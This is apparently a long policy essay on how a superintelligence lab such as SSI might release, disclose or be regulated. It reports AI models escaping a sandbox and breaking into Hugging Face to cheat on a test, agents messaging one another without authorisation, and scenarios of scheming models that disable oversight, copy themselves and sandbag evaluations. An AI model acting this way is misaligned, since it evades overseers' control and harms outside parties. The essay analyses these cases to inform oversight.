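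In the same announcement, Anthropic admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. About a week later, it publicly released one, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). It kept access to the companion model, Mythos 5, restricted (Poireault, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, 2026).

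Government bodies, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that would unlock a wide range of its hacking abilities. Anthropic still thought somebody probably would eventually. It explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it tried to make such tricks hard to find and stored customers' data for 30 days to catch people who used them. The directive made Anthropic withdraw both models on June 12, and Fortune (2026) reported their return on July 1.

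Nine weeks passed between the first announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. The safeguards may have been almost ready on June 2, or Anthropic may have accepted weaker safeguards than it had wanted. Outsiders could not tell which, and they had no say in when the next step came.

Anthropic has since made the arrangement permanent. Fable and Mythos are now one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In October Anthropic also divided its programme for security professionals into three levels of access. OpenAI released GPT-2 to the public in progressively larger versions, whereas Anthropic releases the same model to wider groups of users or with fewer restrictions.

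OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra in steps on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests. It then gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in a programme named Daybreak Access, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", but OpenAI reserved the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Semafor, in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), compared the phased release with Anthropic's treatment of Mythos and wrote that it would let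 businesses deal with vulnerabilities first.

A few days is hardly enough for a large bank to install one urgent fix on all its machines. The restriction on hacking abilities probably protects the bank more than early access does. That restriction depends on OpenAI's safeguards, which the company had strengthened with every launch since February, when it released the first model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Iterative deployment worked here as its defenders intend, because OpenAI could improve its safeguards on weaker models before it needed them for Astra. Anthropic likewise planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before it released anything like Mythos to the public.

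Trusted access serves some purposes of early release better than others. Security teams look for hidden flaws, so they may find the kind that went unnoticed through decades of ordinary use of Linux. The organisations with the most to lose get some time to prepare. The public sees less, though both labs announced what their models could do. The lab also decides whom to protect first, and a hospital outside the programme has to wait.

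SSI could use the same method by lending an early version of its learner to a few dozen hospitals, universities and safety institutes. It would not need a sales force or a new model every few months, so it would keep most of its insulation from the market. Outsiders would also get some experience with the system before it became superhuman.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal for agreed limits

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They gave keeping people in control as their reason both for building AI and for limiting it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the proposal's two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and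 people's own abilities grew, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards in place before passing each threshold.

Altman and Brockman's proposal goes further than iterative deployment because it would govern what a lab builds, not just what it releases. A company that releases nothing, such as SSI, would escape a rule about releases, but under this proposal it would have to stop at each threshold like every other lab and show somebody its safeguards.

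They favour *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts a text of *N* words one at a time, giving the correct words probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. Its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*). A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a better model that always gives it 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that models get most of their intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of data, while other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. He published OpenAI's own scores even though they would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress.

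A lab can measure perplexity before it has built a product, but perplexity is less suitable for the system that Sutskever has in mind. A superintelligent 15-year-old who does not know very much might predict text quite badly and still learn to do almost anything within weeks. If SSI succeeded, its model could stay within a limit based on perplexity while exceeding every limit that mattered. The labs would also need to measure how fast a system learns.

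Altman and Brockman wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not suggest where to set it, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. OpenAI has held versions of this principle for years. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote for OpenAI that decisions to deploy the most powerful systems must have "strong public oversight". They admitted that they did not know how to design that oversight, and Sutskever's own company now operates without it.

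The proposal is better evidence for Sutskever's predictions. Constantin reported that OpenAI had halted the training and testing of its strongest models for a time in September because an AI agent had broken out of its closed training environment. On the same day as the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The labs have become more frightened as their models have become more powerful, just as Sutskever expected. But OpenAI paused after an internal accident that its staff would have seen without any public release, so early releases matter more for convincing outsiders.

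### Where the steps may fail

Releasing weak systems helps only if their successors resemble them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi doubts that they will. He argues that AI has already made several sudden jumps and will make more, and that many trends in the behaviour of today's models would reverse in sufficiently capable ones. When a weak model lies to its users, it gets caught, and its developers train it to stop. A stronger model might learn from the same training to lie only when nobody can check. The developers would see fewer lies with each release until the model was strong enough for its lies to matter.

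This is a serious objection, and shorter steps answer only part of it. They make a lab more likely to notice a gradual change, but not one that a model is hiding. OpenAI also learned from GPT-2 that its fears about the model had been excessive. That lesson might not apply to later models, and a company that learns it several times may be slow to believe the next warning.

The objection is even stronger against a straight shot, because SSI would face the same jump with no experience of its system in outside use. It also can't rely on what other labs have learned. Sutskever clarified in a post that he thinks the other labs' approach will improve but lacks "something important" (quoted by The Decoder in *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). If SSI's system works on different principles, the faults that users found in ChatGPT may be a poor guide to its own. SSI would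 then have more reason than its rivals to release an early version.

Steady releases may also speed up the race. The usual example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Google already had a language model capable of conversation, so ChatGPT's success clearly hurried Google's release, but its effect on the pace of the underlying research is harder to judge. Restricted releases don't solve this problem. Rivals learned what Mythos could do on the day Anthropic announced it, and OpenAI had a model with comparable hacking skills five months later. OpenAI might have had one by then anyway, since such skills improve along with a model's general ability to write code.

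I think this objection is weaker for an ordinary upgrade than for a new method of learning, because rivals could have guessed most of what the upgrade reveals.

SSI is working on a new method, so an early release from SSI would probably speed up the race more than another OpenAI model would.

Releasing AI in steps can only work if takeoff is slow enough. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, where each doubling of ability takes half as long as the last, the sixth to tenth doublings take about three weeks in total, and the tenth takes less than a day. No lab could release a model after each of these doublings and learn anything from its users before the next doubling.

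Anthropic has adopted a rule that would slow such a process down. Landymore reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If each doubling requires a new model, five waits add 70 days, so the last five doublings take about three months instead of three weeks. But a rival that started the same doublings two months later, and did not wait, would finish first. A rule like this therefore works only if the other labs adopt it too, or if the lab that follows it has a long lead.

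Even with the rule, outsiders would have only about two weeks at each step. In that time, a lab could run tests it had prepared in advance, and a few trusted users could look for obvious faults. Project Glasswing's partners had months and still found flaws faster than anyone could repair them. Hospitals, banks and legislatures would have to do most of their preparation before the takeoff began, using what they had learned from weaker systems.

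## The case against building superintelligence in secret

Outsiders can prepare for a takeoff only if they know one is coming. A lab that uses its strongest systems only internally can hide a takeoff from outsiders for months, whatever it later decides about release. Some critics therefore object to the secrecy itself. They think a superintelligence built in secret is more likely to go wrong, and that the few people in charge of it would have too much power even if the system worked perfectly.

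### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, made this case in April 2025 in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task, a higher bar than most definitions set.

The argument starts from a prediction that labs will hide such a system. Kokotajlo guessed that leading labs usually announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government order to stop. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. An AGI project could keep its secret more easily,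 since AI would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

If a lab built superintelligence in secret, only a few dozen people would work on whether the system was *aligned*, meaning that it had the goals its developers intended. An equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo imagines the staff proposing a redesign that would probably let them monitor the system's thoughts. The redesign would take a lot of time and money and produce a weaker system, and nobody could be sure that the monitoring would work. The executives would have to choose between the redesign and keeping a system that seemed to be behaving well, and they would want to believe that the methods they had already approved were sound.

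The small number of checkers matters because, although developers can find and fix most alignment failures, some failures would lead a system to stop its developers from noticing them. Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few of these, and thinks one could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its makers. He wants far more people to look for them, and estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the task.

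Outside scrutiny would help more if outsiders looked for faults in different ways. If each research team had a 5% chance of finding a hidden fault, three teams working independently would have a 14% chance of finding it between them, and fifty would have a 92% chance. Real teams use similar methods and miss similar things, so the gain would be smaller, and even fifty teams would miss a fault that no existing method can detect.

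Kokotajlo doesn't expect the government to solve this problem. He thinks a lab would tell the White House, because a president who already knew about the project would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. The president's staff would then hesitate to consult outside experts for fear of leaks, so the project would gain very few new critics.

Kokotajlo's last step concerns the power of the people in charge, and it applies even if the system is aligned. They could use the system to take over the government, but he also describes smaller temptations. For example, they might fear standing trial for earlier reckless decisions if they gave up control, and ask the AI how to avoid that. He used to think the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, but he now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power.

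Kokotajlo concluded that the most likely result of secret development is a misaligned superhuman system that its owners believe is aligned. This conclusion is the weakest part of the essay, because it depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. He said he was not confident in his argument, and even less confident in his remedies. But secrecy could still be a bad bet if the chance of such a result were only one in ten.

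The argument fits Safe Superintelligence (SSI) unusually well. Kokotajlo worried that a large company would confine its most important work to a few dozen people, and SSI has only about 50 employees. But he also noted that a lab could not easily hide an AGI that learned from millions of customers, and this caveat applies to SSI too. Sutskever's fast learner would pick up most of its skills at work after its release, so the public would see that part of its development, but not the years before it.

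### What a system can do before its release

Secrecy matters partly because a system can do harm before customers have it. Labs use their most advanced models themselves for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, expected this gap to grow and gave SSI as an example. It inferred from SSI's founding statement that the company would very likely keep every system it built before superintelligence, perhaps including AGI, to itself.

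A model can be more dangerous inside a lab than outside it. Researchers often work with versions that never refuse a request. They may also let a model read the company's code, run experiments or start training its successor, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the lab's computers.

Stix and colleagues worried most about *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company tells a system to improve its AI research. The system cuts the cost of training by two-thirds, so the company gives it more computers and less supervision. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow the work, and the system gets a reward whenever it gets around one. It therefore learns to gain resources and avoid oversight, whatever the task. By the time anyone notices, it may have hidden copies of itself, altered the software that monitors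 it and passed its habits on to its successors. Researchers had already seen similar behavior in controlled tests, where models tried to disable their oversight and copy what they took to be their own weights to other computers.

The report also estimates how quickly a lab could pull ahead unseen. It assumes that better algorithms normally make AI training 3 times as efficient each year, and that a lab's own AI raises this to 9 times. Because 9 is 3 × 3, the lab would make two years' normal progress in one. The report calls this a tripling of the rate, but it only doubles the speed. At triple the speed, training would become 27 times as efficient in a year. Either way, the gains come from software, so outsiders would see no new data centre or surge in electricity use to warn them.

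Outsiders learn about a released model from its users, from journalists and from researchers who test it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that an internal system gives them no such signals. The paper also finds that officials often have to know a system exists before they can ask to see it. The rules may also leave it unclear when research becomes a use that the law covers. Inspections on fixed dates can miss changes made between them. A lab might test a system in January, then spend February training it on the company's code and connecting it to new tools. Each change would seem minor, but by March the system could be much more capable than the one tested in January. SSI has no product releases to force it to stop and test a finished version.

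### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 an unreleased model caused harm outside its lab. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems, and it had tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that they did this to cheat on the test by finding the answers there. According to OpenAI (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company had never intended to release, so no rule about releases would have covered it.

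OpenAI's fuller account from August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traces the problem back to May, when AI agents working on separate tasks had begun leaving one another messages in a shared system, which OpenAI had not authorised. One team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not understand its extent. They repaired the system and restarted the tests. Hugging Face detected the later break-in itself and announced it on July 16, three days before OpenAI's security alert. OpenAI admitted that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

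OpenAI also ran the tests without the protections it gives its customers, to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. It was already monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. The current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

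The damage was limited. The models obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Still, the incident shows that a system can do harm before its release. It's weaker evidence about small, secretive labs, because OpenAI is a large company with products. OpenAI's staff saw a warning that never reached the right people, and it might have spread faster in a lab of 50. But OpenAI could extend safeguards it had already built for customers to its internal tests, while a lab without customers has to build them solely to protect itself.

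Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is sharing AI openly, concluded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". The incident doesn't show that wider access to the prototype would have been safer. Publishing the prototype's test scores would not have stopped the incident, but an outside inspector might have stopped it by asking in June which safeguards were switched on.

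### How a few people could take power

The incident involved a system that nobody had told to attack Hugging Face. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers the opposite danger, a system that does exactly what its owner wants. Coups today need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI could do their work, and it would obey whomever its developers chose.

Forethought, a research organisation, describes how a few people inside a lab could use its AI to gain power. The lab automates its research, so most employees no longer need access to its best systems. The chief executive keeps unrestricted access, perhaps arguing that it makes the leadership more productive. A few people then control millions of copies of a system that is expert in strategy, hacking and weapons design. They may be able to hide its abilities, even by training it to do badly on outsiders'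 tests. They might use it to win political influence or break into military computers, or they might build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems and wait for the government to buy them.

Solving alignment does not remove this danger, and may increase it, because someone planning a coup would find an obedient AI more useful than an unreliable one. SSI could therefore keep its technical promise and still leave its leaders with too much power.

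Some of Forethought's routes are hard to imagine for a company like SSI. In one, a lab raises trillions of dollars, builds factories full of robots, and orders the robots to make an army of drones. Governments would notice the factories. Hacking and political manipulation need much less equipment, so they are more plausible for a small lab. How far it could get would depend on its lead. If several labs had similar systems, they could detect and resist one another's attacks. A single-lab release removes that protection, because only one lab has a superintelligence until the release, and that lab decides when to release it.

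Nothing suggests that SSI's founders want to seize power. But Forethought thinks many coup leaders might act only because an easy opportunity arose. If so, rules that prevent such opportunities would stop most attempts, including those by people who had never planned a coup.

### Secret methods, open capabilities

A lab doesn't have to choose between total secrecy and publishing everything. It can hide how its system works while telling outsiders what the system can do and why it should be safe. Kokotajlo, who once thought openness would make the race worse, now supports this compromise. He would keep the weights secret, but once a system passed a certain level he would have the lab:

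- publish its best internal scores on tests of capability
- give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use
- publish a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that the system will not cause a catastrophe, and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission

Under the other proposals, the public would learn less. Stix and colleagues want labs to evaluate systems for scheming before using them internally, limit who can use them, set up an oversight board and plan for disasters with the government. They want the detailed results to go to government agencies and cleared staff, and the public to get only an outline, partly to avoid speeding up the race. Forethought wants more to be published, and wants anything too dangerous to publish to go to many recipients, including legislators from all major parties.

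They disagree mainly about how rivals would react to news of a lab's progress. Kokotajlo thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China's government would find out anyway, as Soviet spies found out about the Manhattan Project. The first claim looks weaker than it did in 2025, because Anthropic has since delayed a model and so could speed up again. American rivals probably know less about SSI's work than Soviet spies knew about the bomb.

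As with an early release, the problem is worse for SSI than for most labs, because rivals would learn from the news that its new method works. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest ways to reduce such harm. A lab could give sensitive facts to auditors and regulators first and publish some of them after a short delay, or publish only summaries. SSI might tell the public that its system had passed a certain level of ability at learning new work, and let inspectors see which tasks the system had learned and how fast.

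Taken together, the proposals suggest roughly this division for a lab like SSI:

| Subject | What the public should know | What only inspectors and officials should see |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The general level of the best internal system, and any dangerous abilities | Full test results, and the system itself |
| Safety case | The main argument, the evidence and the known weaknesses | Details that would help an attacker or the system evade safeguards |
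| Intended goals | Whom the system obeys, what it must refuse and how well it follows these rules | Training records that could reveal a hidden loyalty |
| Governance | Who can use the system, who can stop it and who checks them | Records of what the leaders and staff used it for |

The lab could keep its weights, code and learning method from everyone else, but could not always keep them from inspectors. Forethought wants auditors to check for secret loyalties by examining a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally its training code. SSI's code might contain the idea the whole company depends on, and an inspector could remember it. This is probably SSI's strongest commercial reason to refuse such an inspection.

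### Inspectors inside the lab

Large labs have started to accept this risk. In March 2026 a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first assessment of its kind. After the July incident, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

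Amodei and Altman have since promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. *Embedded Assessments* recommends that evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The lab could remove sensitive information from the report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. To protect its secrets, it could supervise the evaluators, limit what they took out of the building and temporarily bar them from working for rivals. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants and banks.

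These safeguards also address much of the worry that openness helps thieves and reckless competitors. None of the proposals would publish the weights. The risk is greatest in Kokotajlo's plan for ten thousand researchers. Even if only one in a thousand were dishonest, ten people could pass what they learned to a rival or train another model on the system's answers. A dozen inspectors would be much easier to watch but would have far fewer ideas about where to look. SSI could start with inspectors and admit more researchers as its monitoring improved.

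A small lab's staff are easier to vet, and fewer people with access means fewer chances of theft. Stix and colleagues recommend narrower access as systems become more capable, but they also warn that a very small group with strict confidentiality agreements would face almost no oversight. Vetting tends to select people who keep secrets, even though some of the dangers require a whistleblower. It also does little about the founders, who decide whom to hire. A lab can reduce the risks of both theft and weak oversight by letting few people handle the weights and many people see the records of how they were used.

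A fast takeoff could begin and end between two quarterly reports, which would leave ten thousand researchers too little time to study the system. Only inspectors already working inside the lab could respond in time, and they would need someone with the power to stop the work. *Embedded Assessments* proposes that they take serious concerns to a senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and to a government body if those fail to act. If the lab's founders were determined to continue, stopping the work would depend on whether that government body could force them to stop.

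## The case for government control of the project and its release

Many people in Washington and in the AI industry think a government would step in long before a lab's founders could refuse to stop. They argue that a system able to defeat any army would be a matter of national security, and that no state would leave it to a startup. Some want the state to run the project, while others would let companies keep building under laws that allow officials to inspect and stop them.

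### Aschenbrenner's state project

In his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a random San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, and compared it to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner had worked on the OpenAI safety team that Sutskever and Leike led, until OpenAI dismissed him that spring. He dedicated the essay to Sutskever, who announced SSI two weeks after its publication.

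Aschenbrenner extrapolated from the four years in which more computing power and better algorithms took OpenAI's models from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He argued that another gain of that size by 2027 could plausibly produce models able to do an AI researcher's job. A lab could then run millions of copies, which might make ten years' progress in algorithms in one year and so reach superintelligence.

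Aschenbrenner thought the first country to build superintelligence would have an overwhelming military advantage. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons a generation ahead of Iraq's beat one of the world's largest armies in a ground war of 100 hours. He therefore expected China to do all it could to steal the technology, and he thought the labs' security was far too weak to stop it. In his view, only a government could vet the staff, guard the buildings and cut the data centres off from the internet thoroughly enough. He warned that a theft just before the intelligence explosion would wipe out the American lead, including months that the US might have spent on safety.

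He also did not want a chief executive to command such a weapon. A startup has only a board to oversee its chief executive, whereas an elected government has courts, a legislature and a military chain of command, all with a long record. He predicted that the US government would start a project by 2027 or 2028, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government need not nationalise the labs, which might instead work for it under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon.

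This argument is urgent because it assumes a fast takeoff. If several labs instead reach superintelligence at about the same time over some years, as Sutskever expects, a government has time to write rules and no single theft decides the outcome. Spying is a threat at any speed, however. SSI, a company of about 50 people whose most valuable secret may be an idea, would have to defend itself against the intelligence services of a large state.

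In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar plan its leading recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

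The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the Commission offered little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. The recommendation also did not specify who would decide when to release the result. But it shows how a state could overtake SSI without acting against the company. If a national project had first claim on Nvidia's newest machines, SSI would have to wait for the ones it is counting on.

### The case against one national project

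Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman answered such proposals in their December 2024 paper, *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the two assumptions behind a national race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act rationally. They argue that under those assumptions a race defeats its own purpose. A rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it finishes. A state in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds. And a government that succeeded would have so much power over its own citizens that courts and elections might no longer restrain it, so winning the race could end democracy in the United States.

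Their other main claim is that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. For example, a state might value the outcomes at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the rival races. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because the winner may lose control of its system. If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. If racing alone were worth 5 instead, racing would be worth 4*p* + 1 on average, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. The state would then do better by racing whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

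The case for a race depends on whether winning would be safe for the winner. If it would not, the United States gains more from ways for the two countries, it and China, to check on each other than from another six months' lead. Such checks would affect SSI too, because each government would have to vouch for every lab on its territory, and a secretive company that hopes to need far less computing power than its rivals would be the hardest to vouch for.

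In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought examined whether American and allied efforts should merge. A merger would end the race among Western labs, but it might alarm China into racing harder. It would also leave spies fewer places to attack, though each would be a more valuable target. Forethought was unsure which effect would be larger in either case. It was more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because no other lab would have a comparable system to help it notice or resist abuse. It tentatively opposed a merger.

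Aschenbrenner's best arguments are about security and legitimate authority, neither of which requires a single project. A government could guard several labs against theft and inspect them all. But it would need laws that apply to labs before they have products, and legislators have mostly written laws for companies that sell something.

### What the law can demand of a lab that sells nothing

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, comes closest to applying to SSI. It covers any *frontier developer*, a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SSI can afford to train such a model. An H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach that threshold in about 290 days. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $140 million, and SSI has raised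 some $8 billion.

A frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. This can apply even to a developer with no customers, because the term covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer also may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, or punish safety staff who warn the authorities of a serious danger.

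The law's more demanding duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. This last duty would suit SSI better than any other company, but SSI is exempt because money from investors is not revenue. The fines, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. If SSI released a superintelligence in March 2029 and earned billions from it by December, these duties would begin in January 2030. Before then, SSI would only have to publish a short report on the model by the day of release.

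New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models, a test SSI may well have met. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced this test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. The act requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours, but it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, where SSI has no office.

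The European Union's AI Act would apply to SSI even later. Its rules for general-purpose models cover companies that *place a model on the market* in the EU, and the act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Giving a model away counts as placing it on the market if the company does so as part of its business, so SSI would come under the act if it lent its learner to a hospital in Berlin. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a *systemic risk*, and the company must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine offenders up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company without turnover could be fined up to €15 million.

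A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signatories promise to assess risks while a model is still in development, a check that a straight shot lacks. But companies sign mainly to show that they comply with the act, and a lab with nothing on the European market doesn't need to show that. SSI could also leave Europe out of its first release, though the consequences would still affect Europeans.

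| Law | What starts the duties | What SSI owes before any release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; for the fuller duties, revenue above $500 million as well | Incident reports, no misleading claims about catastrophic risk, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar tests, plus a link with New York | Incident reports at most |
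| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Nothing |

Even California's small demands might not apply to SSI. If its method learns from much less data, as SSI is betting, it might build a superintelligence with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and never count as a frontier developer under the state's law. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would close this gap by regulating companies as a whole instead of individual models or uses. The rules could apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year, and SSI cannot keep that spending low if it means to compete.

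The Palo Alto office makes it hard for SSI to avoid California's law, and it brings the staff there under the state's whistleblower protection. A researcher in Tel Aviv who wanted to report a danger probably could not rely on that protection. Israel is outside the EU, and its government chose in 2023 to leave AI mostly to existing regulators instead of passing a general law.

Some people in the field have noticed that laws about products miss the main danger. Toh (2026) argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state laws but concludes that transparency is no longer enough. It also opposes any weaker federal law that would override the state laws. If Congress passed such a law, SSI could lose even its duty to report incidents.

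### Orders from Washington

The federal government has controlled models by executive order and direct instruction. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 in response to a directive that required it only to cut off foreign nationals, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Officials issued the directive after learning that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The restriction extended to foreign employees inside the United States, according to Huxiu's *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), a Chinese analysis. Huxiu compared it to the American "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country.

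A similar order could bar SSI's Israeli staff in Tel Aviv, and any foreign citizens in Palo Alto, from accessing their own company's model, even before a release. SSI could try to move its work to Israel, but it would still depend on American chips, and the US government can restrict their export too.

The rules behind such orders are hard to find. President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI in June, and his administration then wrote a framework for reviewing models. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the framework as a de facto licensing system whose text the government had not published, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A company that has never announced a model might not know whether the framework applies to it.

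In September the White House persuaded the largest labs to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists its commitments, which include internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards. It names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia among the companies at the meeting, but not SSI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

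Critics of these methods don't all want less control. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the release and without clear criteria. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) said that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens free expression. Both criticisms also count against giving the state control of a superintelligence, because officials who can withdraw a chatbot without explanation could decide without explanation who gets to use it.

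### The encryption findings of December 2026

The same officials were already involved in a larger secret. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered flaws in some of the encryption that keeps internet traffic private. Encryption of this kind, such as the encryption on a bank's website, relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, and it is secure only as long as nobody finds a shortcut. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but no one knows a practical way to recover them from the product if it is long enough.

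VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests models, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The labs had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

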